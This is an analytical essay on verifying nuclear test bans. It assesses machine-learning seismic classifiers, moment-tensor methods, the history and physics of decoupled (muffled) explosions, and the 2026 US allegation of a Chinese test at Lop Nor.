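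The problem also affects detection. In *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection*, Abdel Rehem and Arora found that deep-learning detectors did worse in unfamiliar regions than the old method of dividing the short-term average of shaking by the long-term average.

None of these studies tests a classifier on explosions that somebody had tried to disguise, and there seems to be no published study that does. Error rates measured on explosions set off by miners and scientists with nothing to hide may be far too low for a tester who wants to fool the classifier.

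### What a balanced test hides

Kharita and colleagues' headline scores come from a test with equal numbers of each type. They also ran their recommended network on a larger set of events that they had kept out of training, in which earthquakes outnumbered explosions by almost ten to one. These are the event counts:

| Analysts' label | Events | Network agreed | Network disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
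| Earthquake | 33,719 | 29,191 | 4,528 |
| Explosion | 3,490 | 2,882 | 608 |

The network agreed with the analysts about 87 percent of the earthquakes and 83 percent of the explosions. Most of the 4,528 disputed earthquakes went into the explosion pile, which means somewhere between about 2,260 and 4,528 of them. The chance that an event in that pile was really an explosion was therefore at most

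2,882 ÷ (2,882 + 2,260) ≈ 56 percent,

and possibly as low as 39 percent. With equal numbers of earthquakes and explosions, the same error rates would have given 86 to 92 percent.

The network would raise too many false alarms to be useful for finding secret nuclear tests. The IDC screens more than 20,000 earthquakes a year. If the network worked equally well on them, and there were one secret test per decade, then for every test it would label between 13,000 and 27,000 earthquakes as explosions. Fewer than one flag in 15,000 would be a nuclear test. Mine blasts would add more flags, since the network is supposed to label those as explosions. Nobody has proposed using the network this way, and it would be unfair to judge it as a treaty instrument. But a reader couldn't work out the number of false alarms from "92 percent accurate" alone.

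Some of the network's apparent mistakes were errors in the analysts' labels. Three senior analysts reviewed up to 50 events that had been labeled as earthquakes but that the network had confidently classified as something else, and they agreed that nine were explosions. Kharita and colleagues estimate that between 0.2 and 5 percent of the earthquake labels are wrong. Even if 5 percent are wrong, those errors would explain well under half of the disagreements between the network and the analysts.

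Requiring higher confidence removes only some of the false alarms. The network gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.9 for 1,652 of the disputed earthquakes, about 5 percent of all the earthquakes. It did so at more than two stations for 288, or 0.9 percent. That is much lower, but still about nine times the false-alarm rate in the made-up example at the start, where a flag had only a 1 percent chance of being real. A rule requiring high confidence at more than two stations would also miss explosions that only one or two stations had recorded.

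There is a standard correction for a network that learned from balanced data. Its odds need multiplying by the real ratio of explosions to earthquakes. Suppose that the network gives a 99 percent probability of an explosion, which is odds of 99 to 1. If explosions are really a thousand times rarer than earthquakes, the corrected odds are

99 × (1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.1 to 1,

or about 9 percent. This works only if the 99 percent was trustworthy to begin with. Linville and colleagues found that their networks were at least 90 percent certain in 92 percent of single-station predictions. They were also highly certain about events on which they disagreed with the analysts. The researchers concluded that a cut-off on certainty would probably not pick out the events that needed a human check.

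### Physical measurements that carry over

The P-to-S ratio lost little performance in Kong and colleagues' test, which is the best evidence for keeping physical measurements in a classifier. The ratio works because explosions and faults move rock differently, and that difference is much the same in Wyoming and California. A pattern that a network learns may depend on the local geology or on the stations. Other researchers now combine physical measurements with learned patterns. EQTypeNet, which Srivastava (2026) describes in a survey of earlier work, uses the waveform, the spectrogram and the P-to-S ratio for events across China.

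A classifier can also use physical measurements instead of learned patterns. *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring* (Koermer, Carmichael and Williams, 2024), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, combined five such measurements, including depth, the mb-Ms comparison and the complexity of the P wave. Its data covered 280 events, 155 of them explosions, but only 25 events had all five measurements. An older method could learn only from those 25. The new one estimates the range of values that each missing measurement might have had, so it can also learn from the rest.

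It also lets the user say how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an explosion is c times as bad as a false alarm, the program should call an event an explosion whenever its probability p satisfies

c × p > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + c).

With equal costs the threshold is one half, and if a miss is twice as bad it drops to one third. Koermer and colleagues averaged the results over 250 random splits of the data:

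| Method | Explosions missed | Other events called explosions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, complete records only | 51% | 1% | 71% |
| New method, complete records only | 41% | 3% | 75% |
| New method, all records | 12% | 18% | 85% |
| Same, with a miss twice as bad | 9% | 24% | 85% |

The gain in accuracy depends on the mix of events. More than half of the events were explosions, so catching more of them raised accuracy a lot. In a collection with 999 earthquakes for every explosion, the older method would classify about 99 percent of events correctly and the new one, using all records, about 82 percent. The new method might still be better for a government that mainly fears missing a test and has enough analysts to check the false alarms.

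Koermer and colleagues added a check for events that don't resemble anything in the training data. When the program sorts events into several types, it marks an unfamiliar one as an outlier for further analysis. But if it only separates explosions from everything else, it classifies an event that looks explosive but doesn't fit past explosions as a non-explosion. The first approach is safer for a treaty, since a verifier would want to know about a new kind of explosion.

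### The moment-tensor method

Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge (2024), in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*, started from a fuller description of the source, the moment tensor. Its six numbers describe how the rock at the source pushed and pulled in each direction. An ideal explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, while an ideal fault pushes outward along one diagonal and pulls inward along another, with no change in volume.

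Hoggard and colleagues first scaled the six numbers to remove the effect of the event's size. This made each event a point on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, where past earthquakes formed one cloud of points and past explosions another. They found that both clouds were stretched, whereas earlier methods had treated them as round. They therefore fitted an elongated distribution to each cloud and used Bayes' rule to decide which one a new event more probably belongs to.

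The method correctly classified 99 percent of the explosions and 98 percent of the earthquakes from the western United States. It missed two of 140 explosions, a 1983 nuclear test called Crowdie and a 2018 chemical explosion in a deep borehole. It also identified all six North Korean tests, though none of them was very small. This result is more interesting than the 99 percent because the rock in North Korea is different and the sources were real nuclear tests. Seismologists use a model of the Earth to work back from the recordings to the source, which should remove much of the effect of local geology that a waveform network has to learn anew.

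The Royal Astronomical Society's press release *End of nuclear secrecy?* announced that underground tests were now "99% detectable", up from 82 percent. This is misleading because the method only classifies events that stations have already detected and recorded well enough to calculate a moment tensor. It also had two misses in 140, so its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. If it misclassified 2 percent of the 20,000 earthquakes that the IDC screens each year, it would produce about 400 false alarms. Hoggard and colleagues more cautiously present the method as one check among several, and say that the risk of mistaking explosions for earthquakes currently limits the use of screening in verifying test bans.

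### Can analysts check the answer?

A government that wants an on-site inspection can show other states a P-to-S ratio or a moment tensor along with the recordings, and their seismologists can repeat the measurement and argue about it. A network's score is much harder to argue about, because another country that runs the same network and gets the same score only confirms that the software works. Linville and colleagues admit that their networks achieve their accuracy "at the cost of transparency".

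Researchers have tried to find out what the networks rely on. Linville and colleagues blanked out small patches of the spectrogram and found that, for earthquakes 50 to 75 kilometres away, removing sideways S-wave motion between 5 and 10 hertz reduced performance most. Kong and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which calculates how strongly each part of a recording contributed to the network's answer. Their network relied mainly on the P and S waves, and relied more on the P waves for explosions close to the station. Both results fit the physics, which makes it less likely that the networks were relying on noise or processing artifacts.

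These explanations show which part of a recording influenced the network's decision, but not which feature of that part the network used. An important stretch of P wave could carry a mark of the explosion or of the rock the wave passed through. The studies also don't fully agree. Kong and colleagues' network relied on high-frequency P waves, while for explosions Kharita and colleagues' network relied mostly on energy between 1 and 5 hertz. This may be because the first was trained on single shots and the second on quarry blasts, so each learned the features of its own kind of explosion. However, Kharita and colleagues' finding comes from a handful of example recordings, so it is weak evidence.

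The argument for trained classifiers is that a verifier cannot investigate an event it never notices. Neural networks outperformed the P-to-S ratio in Kiruna and in the regions where Kong and colleagues trained theirs, and according to the abstract on model ensembling, they can often outperform traditional methods when signals are weak. Physical measurements may not be available at all for a weak signal. Kong and colleagues, for example, accepted a P-to-S ratio only if the signal was more than twice as strong as the noise. The ratio can also transfer poorly between regions, since Kharita and colleagues note that at short distances it often needs calibrating for each one.

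The two sides partly have different uses in mind. If a network only picks out events for analysts to examine, its decisions don't need to be explainable, because the analysts will make their own measurements. The Utah networks were already useful for finding mistakes in the catalogue. Using a network to remove events from the list is far riskier, since nobody may ever look at them again. The hardest cases are faint events that a network classifies confidently but for which nobody can measure a reliable ratio. Kong and colleagues suggest training the combined model to fall back on its learned patterns when the ratio is missing, but the network that relied on those patterns alone performed much worse in new regions.

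## Decoupled explosions: how experts judged a way to hide tests

The classifiers were trained on explosions that miners and scientists had no reason to hide. A government that wanted to hide a nuclear test might try decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large cavity. Most of the energy then goes into raising the pressure of the gas in the cavity, and less of it shakes the ground than in an ordinary test, where the device sits in close contact with the rock. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) compares the effect to a stealth aircraft that looks smaller on radar. American physicists had worked out the idea by 1959, and it has come up in test-ban debates ever since.

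### Geneva, 1958 and 1959

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and concluded that a control system was feasible. According to Barth's 1998 history, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the experts had seismic recordings of only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test.

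New American tests in the autumn soon cast doubt on that conclusion, suggesting that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Meanwhile Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, had suggested that scientists at RAND, a research institute in California, study how to conceal an underground test. Their theory implied that setting off a bomb in an underground chamber could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. If that was right, Barth points out, the planned network would have missed an explosion 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

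The Americans now had to decide whether to explain to the Soviet Union how it could cheat. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who took part in the talks and later sat on the Vela panel, recalls in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe* (2005) that the president's science advisers favoured disclosure because the idea would become public anyway, and American scientists would lose credibility if they had kept quiet. The delegation asked Hans Bethe to present it. Bethe had concluded that the theory was sound and was known to want a ban, so the Soviets would find it harder to dismiss the idea as sabotage. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who had helped develop the theory and opposed a ban, also argued for it.

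Accounts of the Soviet reaction differ. Panofsky remembered the Soviet scientists as stunned but unwilling to contradict the physics. Barth, who quotes from the exchanges, reports that they attacked the theory. One said a big cavity would make essentially no difference, and another said it might even strengthen the signal. Barth's version is probably more accurate, since Panofsky was writing 45 years later. The head of the Soviet delegation also asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to keep it from ending.

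The scientists divided by nationality on much else. Using the same American tests, the US side calculated that a one-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 3.65, while the Soviet side left out the smaller explosions and got 4.2. The Americans therefore expected about 25,000 earthquakes a year above their magnitude, and the Soviets expected 3,000 above theirs. Each side's answer suited its government. Bethe's support for decoupling deserves more weight because it hurt a treaty he wanted, though it was evidence only for the basic physics, not for the factor of 300.

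James Killian, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, proposed measuring the effect by experiment. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, a top-secret note to his successor, he recommended telling the Soviets everything and offering them joint tests, including nuclear ones, because he doubted that anything less would convince people. If the effect proved very large, the United States might have to drop monitoring of underground tests from its plans. If it proved much smaller than the theory implied, negotiators would have a solid basis for designing a monitoring network. He hoped for an answer within two years.

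The partial ban of 1963 came before any such answer and left out underground tests. Decoupling was one reason, but the two governments also couldn't agree on the number of inspections. Decoupling made that disagreement harder to resolve, because inspectors can't visit the site of an explosion that nobody has detected.

### What two nuclear tests showed

Scientists measure the effect with the decoupling factor, the true yield of an explosion divided by the yield estimated from its seismic waves. A factor of 1 means no muffling. The main public review of the evidence is the US National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), in which an expert committee assessed what the treaty would mean for the United States.

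| Source of the figure | Material | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|
| RAND theory, late 1950s | Not specified | Up to 300 |
| US Sterling test, 1966 | Salt | 70, give or take 8 |
| Soviet test at Azgir, 1976 | Salt | 10 to 20 |
| Committee's estimate, from chemical explosions | Hard rock | 20 to 40 |

Sterling had a yield of 380 tons, but its seismic waves were only as strong as those of an ordinary explosion of about 5.4 tons. This reduction, by a factor of 70, is still the largest on record. The Azgir test had a yield above one kiloton and was muffled much less. Both tests took place in cavities left by earlier, much larger nuclear explosions. A secret tester could hardly do the same, because seismologists would easily detect the explosion that made the cavity.

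These two are the only nuclear tests that the National Academies committee accepted as decoupled. Nobody is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock. The estimate of 20 to 40 comes from chemical explosions of about ten tons or less, and chemical explosives are much less energy-dense than a nuclear device. If muffling weakens with explosion size in hard rock, as it seems to have done in salt, the estimate may be too high for larger tests. The committee said scientists don't properly understand why the effect varies in this way.

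Theoretical calculations have also been inaccurate, overestimating the measured factors by between 1.8 and 4 times, perhaps because real rock contains cracks and doesn't simply spring back. Because of this uncertainty, an evader would have to plan for weak muffling, while a government worried about cheating would have to plan for strong muffling.

An earlier National Academies study concluded in 2002 that nobody could confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. The 2012 committee found that decoupling became less credible as yields rose above about one kiloton. It had little new evidence about decoupling itself, but monitoring had improved considerably. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres can pick up higher-frequency waves, which a cavity muffles less. The only other way of disguising a detectable test that the committee took seriously was hiding it among mine blasts, which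 it thought less credible than in 2002.

### Is a possibility enough to reject a ban?

Early opponents of a test ban drew a much broader conclusion. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Goal of Peace* (1960) is an address by a physicist, almost certainly Teller, who had worked on nuclear weapons from the start. He said that if both sides agreed to stop testing, the United States could not know whether the Russians had stopped, and concluded that "there are no technical methods to police a test ban". He thought that even a 100-kiloton test could be hidden at a tolerable cost.

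That last claim now looks doubtful, since it concerns an explosion about a hundred times the size at which the 2012 committee began to find decoupling hard to believe. But his position was more flexible than the slogan. He was willing to stop atmospheric tests, even unilaterally, and wanted public research into detecting the other kinds, with a treaty for each kind once someone could verify it.

Tests in outer space show the weakness of rejecting a test ban over any possible evasion. By 1959, American scientists had concluded that a country could hide a test of up to 500 kilotons there. Panofsky chaired a panel on such tests that included both Bethe and Teller. It accepted that they were feasible, but it also worked out how much money and how many people they would require. The report clearly implied that attempting them would divert so much Soviet effort from other military work that American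 security might benefit. All the members endorsed the report, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in space.

Panofsky objected that the evasion schemes assumed that the Soviets "would do what they could do". A way of cheating matters only if the gain would justify the expense and risk. The National Academies committee says that remote sensors essentially cannot detect nuclear tests with extremely small yields. Anyone who demands that monitors rule out every test must therefore reject a ban with no yield threshold, however good the monitoring gets. Such a demand can't be used to distinguish a well-monitored treaty from a badly monitored one.

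Later opponents had a better argument, that tests small enough to hide might still be worth carrying out. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008), a guide to the debate for members of Congress, quotes six former US defence secretaries who said tests below one kiloton could go undetected and be militarily useful. The National Academies committee partly agreed. It thought Russia could use small secret tests to modernise its weapons, or even to develop new low-yield ones. But it knew of no gain from such tests that would force the United States to resume its own, and it warned that a worldwide return to full-scale testing would probably create new strategic threats.

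That is the right comparison, rather than one with perfect compliance, because without a ban other countries could openly carry out the small tests they might otherwise hide, and much larger ones too. The former secretaries could still reply that the United States would keep to the ban while a rival cheated, and so would fall behind in a way it wouldn't if everyone were free to test. How much that matters depends on how useful small tests are for developing weapons, which seismologists can't judge.

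Robert Monroe, a former head of the US Defense Nuclear Agency, argued that public studies are bound to be too optimistic because scientists publish their improvements in detection, while those who work on evasion do so in complete secrecy. That asymmetry is real, but his argument would apply whether evaders had made great progress or none. It is therefore a reason to be less certain of the studies' conclusions, not evidence that evasion works. Governments also keep some of their detection methods secret, and senators who vote on a treaty can see classified evidence about both detection and evasion.

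### What an evader would have to get right

Supporters of a ban answer that muffling the seismic waves solves only part of the evader's problem. Radioactive gas must also stay underground, nothing suspicious can be visible to satellites, and nobody involved can reveal the secret. An evader would have to do all this with little practice and without knowing how sensitive the American sensors are. The Congressional Research Service describes the hope that a government would take so many precautions that the test would no longer be worth the trouble.

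Precautions against one kind of detection can make another kind easier. According to the National Academies committee, a fully decoupled explosion in hard rock is likely to leak radioactive material through cracks. Even after many underground tests, the United States misjudged the geology of the site for one called Baneberry, which leaked as a result.

Critics of the treaty reply that some precautions would work against several sensors at once, so the evader's risks aren't independent and can't simply be multiplied.

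The committee applied similar arithmetic to repeated tests. A tester with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection once would have an 81 percent chance of escaping twice and a 73 percent chance of escaping three times. These figures assume that each test's chance of detection is independent of the others. If the tester's method works, later tests are less likely to be detected than the figures suggest, and if the method is flawed, they are more likely to be. Repetition still adds risk, and weapon designers have usually wanted several tests, but the committee acknowledged that one might be enough for some purposes, such as confirming the repair of a faulty warhead.

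The claim about lack of practice applies more to some countries than others. The committee judged that Russia and China were the most capable of evasive testing, while countries with less experience would face serious costs and great uncertainty about whether they had hidden the test. A beginner may not know the yield of its device in advance, so it would have to aim for a low yield to be safe, and would learn less from the test. Even Russia and China, with much more relevant experience, have no known nuclear test in a hard-rock cavity to learn from.

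Supporters also understate how much an evader would know about the sensors. Member states receive the data from the treaty's network, so they can learn a great deal about what it records, but they don't know the limits of the separate American system. Critics reply that Washington might not disclose what that system detected, to avoid revealing how good it is. Washington could still act privately. The Carter administration did so when it complained to Moscow about yields, although the complaint turned out to be mistaken. But secret evidence would do little to win the 30 votes needed for an inspection.

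The supporters' case is strong for large tests and for countries that have never tested before. It is weakest for a single very small test by Russia or China. Physics can narrow the disagreement to that case, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable there. Daley sees both the inspection quotas of 1963 and the standards that each side applied to decoupling as political judgments.

### The Nevada experiments

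The 2012 committee recommended that if the United States was still worried about decoupling, it should study it with modern experiments and computer models. American laboratories are now doing this in a tunnel at the old Nevada test site. On 18 October 2023, they set off 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosives in an underground chamber there. In *Explosive evidence*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Arena (2025) calls this arguably the most significant experiment up to then in a planned series of seven.

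The instruments recorded ground motion, low-pitched sound and electromagnetic signals, and samplers collected gases, including tracers that the team had added to see how gas moves through the rock. NNSA (2023) said that the measurements would help check new models of explosions and new detection software. Stephen Myers of Lawrence Livermore explained in the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024) that computers can now simulate an explosion in great detail, but researchers can only check the simulation by comparing it with a real explosion. By March 2025, Arena reports, the data had already led scientists to revise some of their ideas about how electromagnetic waves and carbon monoxide travel through the rock at the site.

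Another experiment in the same tunnel, on 30 September 2026, was aimed at decoupling. According to *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026), NNSA described this as the type of test that the United States says China carried out in June 2020, an allegation China calls "entirely unfounded". The NNSA's administrator said that "you cannot evade American innovation", which is a message to other governments rather than a finding. The announcement gives neither the size of the explosion nor a measured decoupling factor, so it doesn't yet change the 2012 estimates.

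Even good results will leave some of the old doubt. The experiments use chemical explosives, and Myers said that no single experiment can reproduce all the signals of a nuclear explosion, which is why the laboratories planned seven. Killian thought only nuclear tests would be convincing, but a comprehensive ban forbids them, so its supporters will always have to rely on indirect evidence about decoupling. Better measurements could also help an evader judge how well muffling works, although the seismic data the laboratories share will let researchers in any country improve their detectors.

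Other work at Los Alamos has reopened the question of whether earthquakes can hide the signals of explosions. The National Academies study had concluded in 2012 that they could not do so effectively. *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes* (Carmichael, 2025) describes a test of that conclusion with correlation detectors, which look for waves that match a recording of an earlier explosion. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz found that one such detector picked up the signal of a 1.7-ton buried explosion 97 percent of the time in ordinary background noise, but 37 percent of the time when the signal overlapped with that of an earthquake.

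This result shows that a detection rate measured under quiet conditions can be far too high for other conditions. The researchers got it by adding explosion signals to earthquake recordings, and it concerns one very small explosion and one type of detector. It doesn't show that a government could deliberately make a test overlap with an earthquake, or that a larger test would be hidden in the same way. Monroe could fairly cite it as a case in which a public study had been too optimistic, but the correction also came from public research.

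## The charge that China tested at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020

The United States says China has already used decoupling to hide a nuclear test. It made the charge on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. His statement, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, included no evidence.

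This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking the CTBT, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). In August 2019 the State Department had said that China probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not conclude that any of them broke the treaty.

### Two statements from Vienna

The CTBTO answered within hours. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

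On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, disclosed some evidence at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 signal at 09:18 UTC, and he placed its source at Lop Nor, about 720 kilometres away. In a second statement the same day, CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave, but that with this data alone it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

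The two statements are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Both give the network's threshold as a yield of about 500 tonnes. Below that level, a station may still record waves, but often too few to identify their source. The first statement therefore meant that the CTBTO had found nothing it could recognise as resembling a nuclear test, which is consistent with the second statement's report of something too small to identify. By the Semipalatinsk formula, an ordinary 500-tonne test would have a magnitude of about 4.2, so its waves would be roughly 30 times as large as those of a magnitude 2.75 event.

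The IDC's reviewed bulletin would not have listed such an event either, because a listing requires signals from three primary stations. The Norwegian institute NORSAR pointed out that only a station in Kazakhstan had detected these two events (Osugi 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*).

The first statement was still badly worded. In ordinary usage, an event too faint to identify is also "consistent with" an explosion, so readers could easily take the statement as clearing China. China's ambassador in Vienna used it that way on 11 February, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The statement also addressed reports of a test in the hundreds of tonnes on 22 June, although DiNanno had given that size only for tests that China was preparing.

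The CTBTO had raised expectations too high beforehand. When President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing, Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet", which was never true of very small explosions. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, was much more careful. On 23 February 2026 he told the Geneva conference that the network registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of everything it records, at least with today's technology.

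### What a magnitude of 2.75 could mean

Yeaw made three claims of very different strength: that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear, and that China had muffled it.

He was most confident about the first on 17 February, when he saw "very little possibility" of anything else, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, and ruled out an earthquake entirely, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. Six days later in Geneva he used a phrase that is easier to defend, "probable explosion", as quoted in Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He said that the judgment came from comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and that the signal looked like a single shot rather than a mine blast.

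Seismic recordings alone can't show that the second claim is true for an event this small. New Kerala nevertheless quotes Yeaw as saying that a self-sustaining chain reaction was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs", though the yield was impossible to tell. AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) reports his later estimate that the signal matched either a 10-tonne nuclear explosion or 5 tonnes of conventional explosive, if the device was in close contact with hard rock. The American laboratories set off three times that much chemical explosive in their Nevada tunnel in 2023, and China could legally have done something similar.

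Other estimates of the size agree fairly well if nothing muffled the waves. Osugi reports that NORSAR put it at 3 to 15 tonnes, and the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5, though this again extrapolates far below the explosions used to calibrate it. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that if China muffled the explosion in a cavity, the yield might be hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. No public evidence shows that a cavity existed. The small signal fits a muffled test, a small explosion or a small earthquake equally well.

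### Four readings of the same day

Two further studies looked elsewhere for traces of a test. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports a search of the treaty network's recordings for events that the IDC had not listed. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares satellite photographs of the test site.

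| Who | Evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yeaw, US State Department | Signal at the station in Kazakhstan | Almost certainly an explosion, later "probable" |
| NORSAR | The same signal | P waves strong compared with S waves, as in an explosion; cannot confirm or refute a test |
| Kitov | Network recordings, 21 to 23 June 2020 | 30 automatically built events, most of them probably industrial |
| Rodgers and Bermudez, CSIS | Images from 26 March and 25 June 2020 | No significant change; inconclusive |

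NORSAR is cautious mostly because it had only one good station. Liang quotes its warning that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly in that situation. An explosion can also look like an earthquake at a single station. At Mudanjiang, North Korea's test of January 2016 looked almost like an aftershock, and the 2020 signal was far weaker than that test's. The ratio makes an explosion more likely, but it doesn't justify the confidence Yeaw first expressed.

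The location is just as uncertain. The CTBTO's coordinates for its two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. These coordinates are probably too rough to clear China in the way that a better location cleared Russia in 1997. At 10:38 UTC on the same day, an unrelated earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck elsewhere in Xinjiang, the region that contains Lop Nor. EMSC (2020), a European earthquake centre, used 17 stations to locate it, and the IDC had P waves from 19, yet their positions differ by about 44 kilometres. There is much less data on the 09:18 source, so it could have been at the test site or a long way from it.

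Kitov's search covered an area slightly larger than mainland France. He used 76 earlier events as templates for cross-correlation, which searches for waves with similar shapes. The software built 30 events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed them. The IDC's own reviewed bulletin listed only one event from the area that day, the 10:38 earthquake, which Kitov considers too strong to mistake for a test.

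He thinks most of the 30 came from open-pit mines and other industry, because 20 of them fell between 6:00 and 15:00. Only four fell between midnight and 6:00 or between 18:00 and 23:00, and the other six fell in the remaining four hours. If these are local times, the pattern looks very much like a working day. If they are in UTC, as the IDC's times normally are, the busy period ran from about noon to 9 p.m. solar time in Xinjiang, which fits mining less well. In either case, his explanation is supported by the fact that many of the events came from places with a history of mining or other industrial activity.

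Kitov's results can't rule out a Chinese test that day. He worked from news reports that gave only a date, and he doesn't say whether any of his events match the 09:18 signal. At the nearer stations, which matter most for tiny events, a template detects only events within several kilometres of it. Large parts of the area had no template that close, so the search could easily have missed a small explosion there.

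The satellite images have similar gaps. They cover the northern tunnel area, where China used to carry out its smaller underground tests, but the site is large and a test could have taken place elsewhere. If crews had finished the visible preparations before 26 March, the later photograph would look much the same. Rodgers and Bermudez acknowledge that a test in those tunnels might have left no visible signs. They also found no sign of the event in several public earthquake databases. Jeffrey Lewis, who had questioned the 2010 North Korean case, found none either when he checked public seismic data for NPR. Such searches are a good way to check for a large explosion, but a magnitude 2.75 event in this region could easily go unlisted. Kitov estimates that even the IDC's catalogue for the wider area is incomplete below about magnitude 4.

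### The earthquake of February 2022

A larger event near the same site, an earthquake with an mb of 4.8 on 27 February 2022, was much easier to identify. Stations as far away as Alaska recorded it clearly. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waves at stations across central Asia with those of earlier events, and found that they looked more like waves from past earthquakes than from past Chinese nuclear tests.

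Its waves were roughly 100 times as large as those of the 2020 event, so seismologists could compare many paths through the Earth, and unusual rock under one station mattered less. They could also compare it with real nuclear tests of similar size. The smallest documented Chinese test shown in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) had a magnitude of 4.9. There is no public recording of a confirmed Chinese nuclear test anywhere near magnitude 2.75, so analysts have to assume that the signs of an explosion stay the same when the waves are more than 100 times smaller.

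### Why that date?

The strength of the 09:18 signal as evidence also depends on how American analysts found it. Kitov lists about ten events a day across his area, so small tremors and blasts are common there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an innocent event near the test site produces a signal in Kazakhstan with explosion-like ratios once a month. If secret intelligence had already pointed to a test on 22 June, the chance of such a signal appearing that day by coincidence would be only about 3 percent, and the seismic evidence would be a useful confirmation. But if analysts had searched five years of recordings for explosion-like signals, they should have expected about 60 innocent ones, and this one would be very weak evidence of a test.

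Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings, but it may well have some. DiNanno said that the Chinese military had tried to conceal its tests because it knew they broke China's commitments, and nobody could learn that from a seismogram. An intercepted message or a human source could explain why he was so definite. But the public can't weigh evidence it hasn't seen, and American officials were also confident about Soviet yields in the 1980s.

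Later American statements alleged more tests without making the charge easier to check. On 23 February a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that "there have been others". According to United24 Media, the Washington Post reported on 9 March that American intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. Dates and times for the other alleged tests would let seismologists in other countries search their own archives, and a repeated pattern at one place would be much stronger evidence than a single weak signal.

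### China's denial and American plans to test

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" on 11 February and said Washington was making up a pretext to resume its own tests. China's ambassador in Geneva told the conference on 23 February that his country had never violated the treaty. Neither offered another explanation for the signal.

The timing gives the pretext theory some support. In October 2025 Trump said that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno cited that instruction in his speech immediately before accusing China. Yeaw then said that an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard", and that China and Russia had set the standard. So the charge is part of the official case for American tests. It could also matter legally, because the American moratorium has a clause allowing testing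 to resume if another state tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP.

But the State Department had raised concerns about Lop Nor in 2019, six years before Trump announced the testing plan. The plan is also vague, because the energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Osugi finds the connection between the accusation and the testing plans unclear. A political motive can explain why the administration published the charge when it did, but it is almost no evidence of what shook the ground in 2020.

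Even if the charge is true, it is also a weak argument for new American tests. SWP counts 1,054 American tests and 45 Chinese ones. SWP and the CSIS analysts conclude that China would learn more from a general return to testing than the United States would.

### The German case for taking the charge seriously

SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive, but thinks Germany should seriously consider that China did test and that June 2020 was not an isolated case. It argues partly from motive, because China's weapon designers have little test data and their instruments were poor by American standards. China has also expanded its arsenal from about 300 to 600 warheads and may want new types. Satellite images from 2020 to 2024 show new roads, tunnels and explosives stores at Lop Nor, though SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites.

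In SWP's view, China's behaviour also counts against it. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the Nevada site, and both governments declined. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States accepts near its own site. China's refusals make it harder for China to show that it did not test, but ordinary military secrecy could also explain them.

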